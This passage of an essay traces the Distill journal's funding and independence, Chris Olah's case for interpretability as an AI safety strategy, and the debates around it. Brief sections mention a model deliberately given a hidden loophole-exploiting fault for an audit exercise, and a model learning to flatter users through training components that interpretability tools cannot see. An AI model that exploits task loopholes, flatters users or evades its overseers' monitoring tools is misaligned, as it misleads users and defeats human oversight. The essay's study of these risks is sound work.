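| Open Philanthropy | Deep understanding of machine learning, and contact with people who have it | Staff to administer the prize | $25,000 |

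### The grant filed under AI risk

Open Philanthropy was the only backer to connect its support with the dangers of AI. It filed the grant under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", one of its funding areas, and staff member Daniel Dewey investigated it. Its first reason, which any of the other backers might have given, was that explaining machine learning is important work that institutions often don't support. It then listed benefits it thought might follow, each leading to safety in a different way.

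The foundation hoped first that the prize would foster a culture of "deeply and fully understanding how machine learning systems work", which it expected could make undesirable side effects less likely. The wording doesn't distinguish between understanding a training method and understanding a particular trained model. A prize for clear explanations would mostly encourage the former, so the foundation was relying on researchers to carry the habit over to the latter. Researchers who are used to asking why a method works might also be quicker to ask why a model gave a strange answer.

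The second benefit was personal contacts. Open Philanthropy wanted to meet machine learning researchers who could think and write clearly about their subject, because it expected that they might also be more willing to do the same about the risks of advanced AI. Their explanations didn't need to relate to safety. A good tutorial on momentum would serve this purpose if its author later took an interest in AI risk.

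Open Philanthropy offered no evidence that clear writers are more open to AI safety than other people. Olah fits the pattern, but he had co-written a paper on AI safety before the prize existed. Clear thinkers might equally find the arguments about AI risk weak. Even so, the foundation risked little, since administering the prize would put it in touch with many good explainers. It could follow up with the people behind the 59 submissions whether or not anyone won.

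Open Philanthropy mentioned interpretability last. It believed clear explanations of machine learning could eventually make systems more interpretable and transparent, which could help reduce the risks. But it added that this was "not a major consideration in our decision".

That remark is easy to overlook now because Olah became famous for interpretability and the link between his two interests seems obvious. But in March 2017 that link wasn't the main appeal, even for the backer most concerned about advanced AI. Distill had not yet published *Feature Visualization*, and nothing it had published came close to showing how a large network reaches its answers. The foundation's own explanation is evidence against citing this grant as proof that people funded Distill as interpretability research for safety.

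Open Philanthropy also estimated what would have happened without its help. It thought there was a 60% chance that someone would have run the prize just as well, a 30% chance that someone would have run it less well, and a 10% chance that it wouldn't have happened at all.

These figures give a rough idea of what the foundation expected to get for its money. Let V be the value of the prize when run well, and q the share of that value that would survive if it were run less well. Without the grant, the expected value is

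0.6V + 0.3qV

If the grant guarantees a well-run prize, worth V, it adds (0.4 − 0.3q)V, where q is the value of a badly run prize as a fraction of V. Open Philanthropy didn't estimate q. If a badly run prize is worth half as much as a well-run one, the grant adds a quarter of V, in return for a fifth of the fund and some staff time. If a badly run prize is worth nearly as much as a well-run one, the grant adds only slightly more than a tenth of V.

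The guarantee is doubtful, since the organisers seem never to have chosen a winner. Open Philanthropy had expected its help with administration to be significant, but it had apparently not considered that the judging might fail.

### Was Distill a Google journal?

In the launch announcement, Carter and Olah called Distill "an independent organization", and Mohamed and King also used the word "independent". In June 2018 the publisher Kent Anderson disputed this in The Scholarly Kitchen, writing that Distill appeared to be a "house" journal, one that a company runs largely for its own people. Google owned Distill's web domain, and one author had recently called it "Google Distill" in a blog post. Anderson found no record that either Distill or its publisher, the "Distill Working Group", was a legal entity. Distill's page for librarians describes the working group only as machine learning researchers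 based mostly in San Francisco.

Anderson's figures on authors were his best evidence. Google employees held 21 of the 26 author credits, including 16 held by people at Google Brain, three at Google Cloud and two elsewhere in the company. Editors held 12 of the 26, with six for Olah, five for Carter and one for Arvind Satyanarayan. Nielsen, who was on the steering committee, held one of the five credits from outside Google.

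The count of editors' credits is slightly unfair because it includes Satyanarayan, who became an editor two months after the journal published his article. Without him, the editors held 11 credits. Without Olah's and Carter's credits, ten of the remaining 15 still belonged to Google employees. So the founders' own writing doesn't fully explain Google's share, although that share would also be high if they mainly recruited people they knew.

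Anderson suggested that Google kept the relationship quiet because admitting it published a journal might make it look like a media company instead of a platform for other people's material, and expose it to a publisher's legal liabilities. This is the weakest part of the article. American law protects websites from most claims over what their users post, and they don't lose that protection by also publishing their own material, as Google already did on its blogs. Google had also made its connection with Distill public by announcing the journal on one of those blogs under the names of two employees.

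A commenter pointed out that IBM and Bell Labs had also run house journals. Anderson agreed, but replied that those journals carried the companies' names. His point is a better criticism than the theory about liability, and harder to answer. Readers could see whose interests may have influenced an IBM journal, but had only the founders' assurance that Distill was independent.

The education writer Stephen Downes defended Distill on downes.ca. He answered "no" to the question in Anderson's title, whether Google had become a journal publisher, but partly conceded the point by writing that Google "does publish a fascinating journal called Distill". Downes also called The Scholarly Kitchen largely an advocacy blog for publishing companies. Anderson had spent a career in publishing, and recommended that Distill add an editorial board, a management layer and more of the other things publishers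 provide. Downes replied that people already took Distill seriously, so the traditional journals were the ones that needed to adapt. His reply addresses the complaint that Distill didn't look like a proper journal, but not the question of who controlled it.

Distill's founders gave no public evidence that the journal was legally independent. Editorial independence would require that Google couldn't decide what the journal published, and that editors and their colleagues got no special treatment. Anderson gave no example of Google interfering and didn't name any article that he thought undeserving. Since Distill published its reviews, a sceptic could have searched them for such an article.

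Distill's safeguards were informal at first, and its guidelines acknowledge that the earliest articles were reviewed without any official policy. From August 2018, the rules barred editors from reviewing their own articles and required them to appoint an "acting editor" at arm's length from the authors, whose name would be published with the article. The rules came two months after Anderson's criticism but may not have been a response to it, because Anderson had noticed that the editors were already revising their procedures. The editors blamed the conflicts of interest on the size of the community, in which many people knew each other, and hoped that a larger editorial team would reduce them.

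An acting editor solves only part of the problem, because the editors still chose the acting editor. A researcher deciding whether to reject an article by two well-known people at Google Brain might also think about future jobs or collaborations. Journals in every small field face this difficulty, but it was worse at Distill because so many of its articles came from one company and from its own editors.

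In their 2021 closing notice, Distill's editors defended publishing their own articles in the journal. They said that there were few other people to write them and that some editors had joined only after publishing there. They thought that for every critic there were probably many happy readers who said nothing. They concluded that something was wrong with a structure that "turns a public good into an appearance of corruption".

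They were probably right that the articles were good for readers. But readers can judge only whether an article is clear and useful, not whether a stranger's article of the same quality would have been accepted, which is what the critics wanted to know. The editors decided to hold back several of their own articles, which suggests that they took the criticism seriously, whether or not they thought it was fair.

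Later events count against the idea that Distill was a Google house journal. Olah moved to OpenAI, and in 2020 and 2021 the Circuits thread that he and his colleagues wrote there supplied ten of Distill's 23 pieces. A company that controlled a journal would be unlikely to give so much of it to a competitor. Anderson couldn't have known this in 2018. The figures he collected were accurate, but they fit a journal that belonged to its founders and their circle at least as well as one that belonged to Google.

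### Whose purpose the money shows

Open Philanthropy's file shows that, in March 2017, someone worried about advanced AI could see a case for supporting clear explanation. It doesn't show that Distill's founders had the same case in mind, because backers can have their own reasons for funding a project.

The grant is also less closely connected with the journal than the shared name suggests, because the prize it supported was legally separate. The journal neither funded nor awarded the prize, which was open to work published anywhere, with no preference for Distill. Anderson overlooked this when he wondered how editors who wrote half the journal's articles could fairly award a prize for the best ones. Open Philanthropy gave reasons for supporting a competition, and one can only infer that it would have said the same about the journal.

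Conditions attached to the money would be better evidence of what the backers wanted. Open Philanthropy provided a fifth of the fund and handled the logistics, so it was in a good position to ask for a category for explaining AI safety, but the published terms don't include one. They cover outstanding work on communicating and refining ideas in machine learning "and adjacent topics". There is also no sign that a backer changed what the journal published. Distill published a single article on safety in five years, which would be a poor result if the grant had been meant to steer it towards the subject.

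Olah's reasons deserve more weight than the other donors' because he was also a founder. In a blog post explaining his move to Distill, he cited the lack of a career path for explainers and the need for a neutral place to publish. He also wanted to separate his serious writing on machine learning from his personal site, so that he could use the site for other topics, such as his strong feelings about animal welfare. He didn't mention AI safety, even though he was open enough about his moral concerns to bring up animal welfare in a post about a machine learning journal.

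Still, the founders must soon have known about the connection. Distill's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's page before it went online, and in 2017 the reviewer was probably Olah or Carter. Whoever read it knew that one donor hoped a culture of understanding machine learning deeply would help prevent harm, and was content for the donor to publish that hope under Distill's name.

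## Changing how machine learning is done as a safety strategy

Open Philanthropy gave a few lines of a grant page to its hope that a culture of understanding would make AI safer. Evan Hubinger set out the idea much more fully in November 2019, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.) Hubinger wrote the piece after long discussions with Olah, who by then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. He warned readers that it was an interpretation, but Olah replied that it was "a pretty accurate description of my present views".

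### From benchmarks to bridges

Distill comes at the end of Hubinger's argument, which has five steps:

1. Machine learning researchers compete for the best scores on benchmarks, the standard tests that rank models against each other. They mostly improve their scores by trial and error, without finding out why the winning model works.
2. Better tools for looking inside models could make it normal to understand a model at least partly.
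3. Researchers could then practise deliberate design, which means improving models by understanding why they work. They would learn more about when their models fail, and would also notice how much they still didn't know.
4. Researchers will work this way only if they can make a career of it, and universities mostly hire and promote people for papers with record benchmark scores.
5. Distill offers academic credit for studying and explaining models, because it is a proper journal that other researchers take seriously and cite.

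Olah used bridges to illustrate how people come to notice their ignorance. People who have only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what could go wrong with a bigger one. Once they have watched an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they will worry about any bridge that nobody has analysed. Rozenblit and Keil's experiments give this some support, since people who tried to explain how a zip works found out how little they knew. But a company can know that it only half understands a model and still release it, especially if a rival is about to release one too.

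In a comment under the post, Olah gave an example of how deliberate design might work. GoogLeNet has a cluster of neurons, all formed in one place, that detect curved surfaces and other three-dimensional shapes. An engineer who wanted the classifier to be better at shapes could try adding neurons there. Normally, the engineer learns little more from an experiment than whether the error went up or down. Being sure of finding the one right change among 1,024 takes at least ten yes-or-no answers, and usually many more, because a failed experiment tends to rule out one change rather than half of them.

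Olah was modest about the example. His team had studied GoogLeNet for a long time to conclude that extra neurons might help in one place, while someone else had got much better results by adding layers at random and trying a dozen other changes.

Olah hoped for a field in which many researchers would catalogue what existing models do instead of building new ones. His team had found, for example, that image classifiers detect left-facing and right-facing dogs separately and then combine the two. Olah thought this work would attract people who couldn't afford the computers needed to train the largest models. He also wanted to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already study complicated systems that nobody designed. Distill mattered most for people already in machine learning, whose careers depended on that field's system of credit.

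Olah had other hopes for interpretability besides deliberate design. He thought it was more important to catch problems in models before release. He also hoped to give models feedback on their reasoning and to build "microscope AI", which people would study for its knowledge without letting it act.

These hopes all depend on whether people can understand large networks. Olah thought that with enough effort they could turn a network into something like readable code, though it might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system. Hubinger described this optimism as one of the biggest differences between Olah and many others in AI safety. Olah also suspected that networks become easier to understand as they improve, up to about human level, and that their concepts become increasingly alien beyond that point. When someone asked about AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the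 board game Go better than any person, Olah guessed that it had concepts human players lack, but hoped that people could still understand them with effort.

### Was this the plan in 2017?

Olah endorsed Hubinger's post as an account of his views in 2019, so it may not describe what he wanted when he and Carter founded Distill. *Research Debt* already contained the part about careers and credit, and Hubinger's post adds the link between changing the field and making AI safer.

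Olah probably had this link in mind from the start. He had co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" the year before, and in the post announcing it he wrote that it was essential to ground safety concerns in real machine learning research and to develop practical engineering approaches. This is similar to deliberate design, which also treats safety as part of good engineering.

Olah had also for years known people who worried about AI. In *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, he recalled a dinner in 2012 or 2013 with Dario Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, later of Open Philanthropy. At Google Brain, he tried to interest colleagues in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good, but thought he had only confused them. Someone with that experience might well leave safety out of a pitch to machine learning researchers.

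Some of Distill's backers knew about Olah's safety work. Amodei and colleagues thanked Daniel Dewey, Greg Brockman, Jeff Dean and Ian Goodfellow for helpful discussions of the safety paper, and nine months later all four helped support Distill or its prize. But this overlap may only reflect how small the field was. Google Brain had about 30 people when Olah arrived.

The evidence on the other side is more direct. Olah's 2017 post about moving to Distill gave several reasons for the move, but safety wasn't one of them. When Wiblin asked him about Distill in the 2021 80,000 Hours interview, he talked about getting academic credit for explanations and interactive diagrams. He had no need to be discreet about safety there, since 80,000 Hours is largely for people who worry about problems such as AI risk, and he had already told its listeners that he studied neural networks partly for safety.

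Olah most likely cared about AI safety in 2017 and thought that understanding would generally help, but worked out the full argument later. In their public statements from 2017, none of the founders connected Distill with safer AI through careers and deliberate model design. Distill also hadn't yet published *Feature Visualization*, and it would have been odd to plan a new way of designing models around tools that barely existed.

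Safety was never Olah's only reason for studying neural networks. In 2021 he said he cared about how they work both for safety and because it was such a crazy fact about the world that he wanted to understand it. He had become fascinated by the question at 19. In a comment on Hubinger's post, he admitted that he was probably motivated more by aesthetics than by optimism. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) told an audience how the work might contribute to safety, then said he was moved most by the belief that networks are full of beautiful structure.

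This doesn't weaken the safety argument. But people who would study neural networks anyway have a reason to welcome arguments that the work is important, so it is better to judge the argument on its merits than on Olah's sincerity.

Olah attributed the novelty of these ideas to a community loosely gathered around Distill, and said that microscope AI owed a lot to Carter and Nielsen. He added that not everyone in this community would agree with him, especially about safety and strategy. So even if Olah founded Distill partly to make AI safer, we can't assume that Carter, the other editors or the authors had the same purpose.

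### Does understanding speed up AI?

People who understand why a model works can probably build a more capable one. If the danger is that powerful AI will arrive before anyone can control it, a journal that helps everyone build better models might increase that danger. Olah accepted that interpretability would probably speed up progress in capabilities and that this was a real downside, but he was willing to bet that the benefits would be greater.

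His answer depended on whether deliberate design would outcompete automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a program tries many network designs and keeps the ones that score best. If it does, AI advances faster, but researchers also switch to a safer way of building it. If it doesn't, researchers don't get that benefit, but interpretability hasn't sped up AI progress and can still help them catch problems.

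In the comments, Olah added that automated search and ordinary trial and error were far ahead of interpretability at improving capabilities. He therefore expected interpretability to bring significant benefits well before it sped up capabilities. He wrote that he would be more cautious about this argument if interpretability already seemed to be speeding them up.

The best example he could think of was an article he had co-written for Distill in 2016, about the checkerboard patterns that often appear in computer-generated images. Many image generators start with a small picture and enlarge it. Each pixel of the small picture adds colour to a patch of the large one, and the colours add up where patches overlap. Suppose that each patch is three pixels wide and that neighbouring patches start two pixels apart. Along a row, the number of patches covering each pixel is then

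2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, …

In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so some pixels get colour from four patches, some from two and some from one. Training can correct for the uneven coverage but often doesn't, which leaves a checkerboard pattern. One remedy is to enlarge the picture evenly first and then have the network add detail. Olah was struck that this did more to make models do what people wanted than to raise a benchmark score.

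It is a good example of understanding leading to better design, but not of interpretability doing so, because anyone can predict the pattern by counting overlaps, without looking inside a trained model. Another commenter similarly argued that understanding a particular trained model is great for safety, while understanding why an architecture works does a lot for capabilities and little for safety.

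Olah replied that many people expect knowledge of trained models to lead to better architectures. When he interviewed researchers he respected at leading groups about what would make them care about interpretability, nearly all wanted it to help them improve their models. He concluded that interpretability would advance much faster once it could do this, which is also when it would start to help capabilities.

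This is a serious problem for the strategy. Olah wanted to change the habits of the whole field, but most of the field would change only if understanding produced better models. A change that large would therefore also bring the speed-up that critics feared.

### Partial understanding

Raemon, a commenter, suggested that researchers might understand their designs well enough to build general intelligence but not well enough to make it reliable, a possibility that Olah's answer leaves out. Hubinger replied that evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search, so AI developers could probably do the same without understanding anything. He thought a safer route to AGI was worth finding even if it turned out to be shorter.

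Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned Raemon's approach. He argued that in most of engineering, people make useful things by understanding the parts and putting them together deliberately, while things put together at random either don't work or have unwanted effects. Understanding AI better should therefore directly help people build AI that does what they want. Raemon's worry was about an indirect effect, and required more assumptions about how close the field was to a dangerous middle stage. Shah added that if dangerous AI always came before safe AI, there would be almost no solution except to rush through the middle stage or work in secret. But he thought this reasoning would be less reliable if AI advanced in a sudden jump.

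Shah is right that we shouldn't give every indirect effect as much weight as a direct one. But partial understanding has done harm before, including in the field Olah chose for his analogy. In the early twentieth century, better theories of how suspension bridges carry loads let engineers build lighter and thinner decks, but the theories didn't cover how those decks would move in the wind. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which had such a deck, collapsed in the wind in November 1940, four months after it opened.

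The disagreement can be put into a rough formula. Let B be the safety benefit of deliberate design and C the harm from faster progress. Let p be the chance that understanding gets far enough to bring both, and m the chance that it gets only far enough to speed things up. The expected value of changing the field in this way is

p(B − C) − mC

Olah's answer leaves out m, the chance of partial success, so the bet is good whenever B is greater than C. If m isn't zero, B has to be larger. When B is twice C, for example, the formula becomes (p − m)C, and the bet is good only if full success is more likely than partial success. Shah essentially argues that m is small. Nobody in the discussion estimated these values. Catching problems in finished models would be an additional benefit.

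### A later critic and the replies

Four years later, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded a French centre for AI safety, made a longer case against interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023). He argued that interpretability might do more harm than good, because it can give researchers a false sense that they understand a model and help companies look responsible while they build more powerful ones. He also thought new insights would be easier to use for capabilities than for safety, because researchers have clear measures of what a model can do but not of how safe it is. On this view, people would use interpretability to improve scores on the benchmarks whose dominance Olah wanted to end.

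His main example was the induction head, a small mechanism inside language models. Olah explained in his 2023 talk that it finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and predicts the word that followed it. If an article has already mentioned Shan Carter and the latest word is "Shan", an induction head will predict "Carter". According to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, knowledge of this mechanism had already helped researchers design better architectures.

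The other example was the "logit lens", a technique for reading a model's provisional answer before it finishes computing. Engineers had used a very similar method to make models run faster, but they hadn't cited the logit lens, so they may have developed theirs independently.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to judging new science by the uses people can foresee, and pointed out that nobody could have listed the applications of electricity before knowing what it was. The critique had ended by calling for AI that is safe by design. Ngo replied that the way to achieve this is to understand what happens inside the networks, which is also Olah's argument. Shah added that almost any technique for making AI do what people want could also make it more capable, so the objection wasn't specific to interpretability.

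Ryan Greenblatt had a different doubt, that the detailed kind of interpretability Olah practised would be useful only if it succeeded very ambitiously, and that it was nowhere near doing so. Researchers can test an explanation by replacing part of a model with what the explanation predicts and measuring how well the model still works. In most cases, Greenblatt wrote, the altered model did worse than a much smaller one, even though researchers had picked the parts that were easiest to explain. This is a particular problem for deliberate design, because an engineer can't safely redesign a model using an explanation that leaves out most of what makes it work.

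A full-length reply, *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, argued that a critic who rejects nearly all interpretability has to show that it wouldn't noticeably improve safety in the vast majority of possible futures. That is a fair standard for a sweeping claim. But a laboratory deciding where to put its researchers needs to know whether interpretability is better than the alternatives, and interpretability could do some good without being better.

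About a year and a half after the critique, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed his predictions and thought he had probably been wrong about the harm. He found that interpretability hadn't significantly boosted capabilities, and that it seemed easier to use it to remove an ability from a model than to add one. He still thought it might one day lead to a completely new approach that needs much less data. His change of mind is better evidence than a defender's assurance would be, because he had good reason to look for signs that his warning had come true.

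### How models have improved

The absence of a speed-up was good news for people who had feared one. But by Olah's reasoning, a speed-up and deliberate design should have arrived together, so the absence of a speed-up suggests that deliberate design hadn't arrived either.

Most progress came from elsewhere, above all from scale. In the 2021 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described the "scaling laws" that had excited many researchers. If one plots a model's error against its size, with both on logarithmic scales, the points fall on a remarkably straight line. With L for the error and N for the number of weights, this means that

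L = C · N^(−α)

where C and α are constants that researchers find by experiment (this C has nothing to do with the earlier one). If α were 0.1, a model ten times as large would have about 21% less error, and one a hundred times as large 37% less. The formula doesn't require anyone to know what a single neuron does. A company can use it to plan a better model several years ahead and understand the result no better than the last one.

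Olah hoped to find similar laws for safety, which would let researchers judge the risks of models too large to build yet. Such laws would be valuable, but they are almost the opposite of deliberate design, because they would predict a model's behavior without explaining it.

Apart from scale, trial and error was still the main source of progress in machine learning in 2023. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* quotes Peter Barnett, who thought most other advances had come from people tinkering with architectures to see what worked. Barnett expected tinkering to become more expensive as models grew, which might lead researchers to turn to interpretability for ideas. But AI agents that can run experiments weaken that incentive, because trial and error then takes less of people's time, though not necessarily less computing.

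*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes sceptics who see AI as engineering, which they think should be guided by results and not by anything as vague as understanding. A moderate version of their view holds that, for now, trying things out is more efficient than stopping to develop a theory. The history of momentum supports them, since engineers used it for decades before anyone could explain it well. Their argument is weaker for safety, because trial and error works only when people can survive the errors and recognise them.

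The start-up Goodfire has made the clearest attempt to build models through understanding. It says it wants to build safe and powerful AI "not by scaling alone", and argues that people still can't meaningfully understand, debug or shape what models learn. In February 2026, its *Intentional Design* compared ordinary training to a control system that takes no readings as it runs, like a heater on a timer. Goodfire wants to use interpretability to see what a model is learning and steer it during training, much as a thermostat measures a room's temperature and adjusts the heat. In June 2026, it published work on predicting what a model will learn from its data, and changing what it will learn, before training begins.

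According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Investors evidently think that understanding will pay, and Olah believed the field would have to see that it does before it changed. But a high valuation doesn't show that the method produces better models than scale does, and a company that sells interpretability naturally presents it as the key to AI. Goodfire wants its models to be both powerful and safe, so if it succeeds, the old objection about capabilities will apply again in full.

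Some critics think the method could defeat itself. In a discussion called *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, they consider the idea of splitting each training step into parts that people can interpret, and applying only the parts they want. If g is the full change that training would make to the weights, the tools would split it into

g = g₁ + g₂ + … + r

where each numbered part teaches the model something recognisable and r is whatever the tools can't interpret. Suppose that g₂ would teach the model to flatter its users, and the trainers leave it out. If flattery still reduces the error, the model can learn it through r instead, in a form the tools don't recognise. The trainers would then have a model that flatters people and tools that no longer detect it. One critic concluded that the method is safe only if people can correctly interpret every part, in which case r would be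 zero.

Deliberate design as Hubinger described it carries less of this risk, because people study a finished model and then decide what to change in the next one. But a team that rejects every model with suspicious-looking neurons and trains new ones until none appear may still end up with a model that only looks better.

### Safety checks at the laboratories

Laboratories have gone further in using interpretability to find problems, the use that Olah had ranked above deliberate design. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic and left OpenAI with Olah and others to found it, described its approach in the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He quoted Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Deliberate design was meant to end this situation, which Amodei was still describing six years after Hubinger's post.

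Anthropic had tested its interpretability tools in an exercise where one team deliberately gave a model a hidden fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and several other teams tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability. The exercise shows that the tools can help, but not how much they add to ordinary methods, such as asking the model questions and reading its answers. Charbel-Raphaël noted in his review that the first major studies of deception in AI had relied on models' behaviour, without needing to examine their internals.

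The tools also covered only a small part of any model. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million "features", combinations of neurons that correspond to fairly clear concepts, in a medium-sized model called Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, so this was probably 3% of the total at most. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei was confident that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) it could diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, as an MRI scan does in a patient. But he thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates were right, the most powerful systems could be in use for three to nine years before anyone had a dependable way to examine them.

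Amodei advised against training production models on what interpretability tools find. He compared the tools to a hidden exam, which stops being informative once students can practise on the questions. Even using the results too often to adjust training would gradually make the tools less informative. Following this advice keeps the tools useful for checking safety but limits deliberate design, which depends on using what people learn about one model to build the next. A laboratory that wants both may have to reserve some of its tools solely for checking the finished model.

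The plan to bring people into interpretability worked better than the plan to change the rest of machine learning. Amodei listed interpretability teams at several large companies, along with start-ups, non-profits and academics working on the subject. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, were about interpretability. By then Distill had been on hiatus for almost two years, so newcomers didn't need the credit of publishing there to choose the subject. Universities were slower to accept it. Amodei had heard that a major conference had turned down a popular workshop on interpretability for what looked like a pretext.

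Interpretability researchers now disagree about how to judge their own work. Orgad, Barez and colleagues report in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* a growing concern that much interpretability research has had no practical effect. They want researchers to judge a finding by whether it lets people make concrete decisions or changes outside interpretability. Findings that meet this standard would help a hospital choose a classifier or an engineer fix one.

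*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns against measuring progress in interpretability by results on safety-relevant tasks. Methods that don't look inside the model take less work and compete on the same tasks. The research that survives is then whatever scores well enough, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Olah had hoped that interpretability would make machine learning less dependent on benchmarks, but if the warning is right, interpretability is becoming dependent on them too.

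## Research debt within AI safety research itself

AI safety researchers also used the idea of research debt to describe their own literature. This link is easier to trace than the founders' motives, because it developed in public, mostly on a few websites. LessWrong is a forum for people interested in reasoning and AI, and the AI Alignment Forum is a more technical site connected to it. (Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people want them to.)

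The AI Alignment Forum's wiki page *Distillation & Pedagogy*, last updated in August 2020, is mostly a long quotation from *Research Debt*. Raemon, who had worried in a comment on Hubinger's post that researchers might understand AI only partially, edited the page. It defines distillation as making a complex subject easier to understand, while Olah and Carter also used the word to mean improving the idea itself.

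The word became popular in 2022. In March, Lizka recommended the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and argued that research does good only when the right people understand it. A study of how to prevent the spread of disease may be useless if policymakers can't follow it.

In April, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published *Call For Distillers*, which describes the same problem as Olah and Carter without mentioning them. Wentworth thought many technical alignment researchers were poor at writing up their ideas, and that even good writers published new results more slowly because explaining took so long. He wanted other people to take over much of the explaining, whereas Olah and Carter had wanted researchers to get credit for doing it.

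An "independent" distiller would choose published work, find new examples and explain the intuition behind the mathematics. Wentworth modeled this role on Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety. An "adjunct" distiller would work with one researcher or a small team and regularly write up their thinking, as Mark Xu had done for Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. In both jobs, the distiller does most of the interpretive labor, so researchers and readers spend little time on it.

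### A young field in a hurry

Alignment researchers chose to publish informally. They officially launched the AI Alignment Forum in October 2018, according to EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*. Its founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a conference or a journal, but the internet had made a forum the better choice. Forum posts appear quickly, but no editor makes the writer define terms or cite earlier work.

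The dataset behind *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022) contained 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and only 707 papers from arXiv. It also included hundreds of lecture and interview transcripts, and 420 entries from a newsletter that summarised other people's articles. The number of articles had grown rapidly since 2012.

Newcomers had no standard textbook. *AI risk intro 2 solving the problem* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning its researchers don't yet agree on what the problem is or how to approach it. In August 2022, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland wrote in *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* that no good source explained who was doing what. They expected to make mistakes and hoped readers would correct them. They admitted they knew little about DeepMind's alignment work, and members of DeepMind's safety team then listed their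 projects in the comments.

Many people in AI safety also think they have little time left in which their work could matter, which makes explanations more valuable unless that time is very short. Suppose newcomers need two years of study before they can contribute, and better explanations would cut this to one. If ten years remain, each newcomer gets nine productive years instead of eight, a gain of 12.5%. If four years remain, each gets three instead of two, a gain of 50%. But if only one year remains, newcomers contribute nothing either way, and an author who spends two months on explanations for them has wasted a sixth of the time left.

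### An idea that took two months to explain

Wentworth's own example of slow explanation was a result about "natural abstractions". An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail, as the temperature of a gas leaves out what each molecule is doing. Wentworth hypothesizes that very different minds, including AI systems, will arrive at many of the same summaries. If so, researchers may be able to find familiar concepts even inside a very advanced AI, though Olah suspected they would find alien ones.

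Wentworth had two definitions of a natural abstraction and argued that they were equivalent. By the first, it is information that is still relevant far away. By the second, it is redundant information, which many parts of a system carry at once. Imagine dividing the air in a room into 100 patches, where the temperature of patch i is

xᵢ = T + eᵢ

T is the room's overall temperature, and eᵢ is a random local fluctuation of about one degree. A thermometer at one end of the room roughly measures T but gives no information about the fluctuations at the other end, so only T is relevant at a distance.

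T is also redundant. Averaging all 100 patches gives T to within about 1/√100 = 0.100 degrees, and leaving out one patch raises the error only to 1/√99 ≈ 0.101. But nobody can work out the missing patch's fluctuation from the other 99. Both definitions therefore keep T and discard the fluctuations. The agreement is easy to see in this example, but Wentworth argued that the two definitions agree much more generally.

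Wentworth published the result about two months after working out the rough mathematics, because explaining it took that long. Even then, Wentworth didn't think the explanation was very good and hadn't yet written a good account of why the result was interesting. Daniel Filan soon interviewed Wentworth about the whole programme, including why the hypothesis matters, in AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022).

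In 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long distillation, "Natural Abstractions: Key Claims, Theorems, and Critiques". They listed the programme's main claims, wrote their own precise statements and proofs of some of the results, and explained how these fitted together. They also found serious gaps in the theory and questioned its relevance to alignment. People could then dispute a claim without first piecing it together from Wentworth's posts.

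This distillation produced new proofs and criticisms, so it's a better example of explanation as research than Goh's diagram, though it didn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. It also shows that distillation takes a lot of skill, since someone who could only paraphrase Wentworth wouldn't have found the gaps.

### Contests, courses and what they achieved

Less than three weeks after *Call For Distillers* was published, a student organiser at Berkeley announced a contest for explanations of alignment research. The announcement, *Calling for Student Submissions*, lists several aims besides making research accessible, including recruiting computer science students who had never heard of alignment and letting people find out whether the work suited them.

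The contest drew 48 entries from 26 universities. The five judges all worked on alignment, and two of them scored each entry. To allow for strict and lenient judges, the organiser divided every score by that judge's average, so 50 points from a judge who averaged 40 counted as 1.25. Seventeen entries won prizes. Adam Khoja of Berkeley came first with an explanation of another of Wentworth's ideas. Running the contest took 130 to 150 hours of work, or about three hours per entry, whereas Distill's editors could spend 20 to 80 hours on one article.

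Other projects followed. SERI MATS, a programme in which established researchers train newcomers, included distillation in its activities. Another group announced a course called the Distillation for Alignment Practicum. In August, Julian Hazell's *Another call for EA distillers* extended Wentworth's idea to effective altruism as a whole. The dataset used for *Understanding AI alignment research* included 132 entries from Stampy, a site that answers common questions about AI safety.

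Nobody seems to have measured whether any of this improved alignment research. The contest's organiser reported that the entries had helped her and a couple of other readers. She also reported that some entrants had joined local groups and that the winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS, but this is evidence about recruitment. A simple test would have been to give some readers the original papers and others the winning entries, then ask both groups the same questions.

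Surveys asked people what they found useful, which is easier to find out than whether they understood it. *Quick survey on AI alignment resources* (2022) invited anyone working on or interested in alignment to rate the available resources. Filan's takeaways from a survey of such resources appeared that November, according to LessWrong's *AI alignment fieldbuilding*. One reader was surprised that several supposedly introductory resources had scored poorly, including "Embedded Agency", a well-known series about AI systems that are part of the world they reason about. But people can rate an explanation highly without understanding it, as Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's experiment with physics videos showed.

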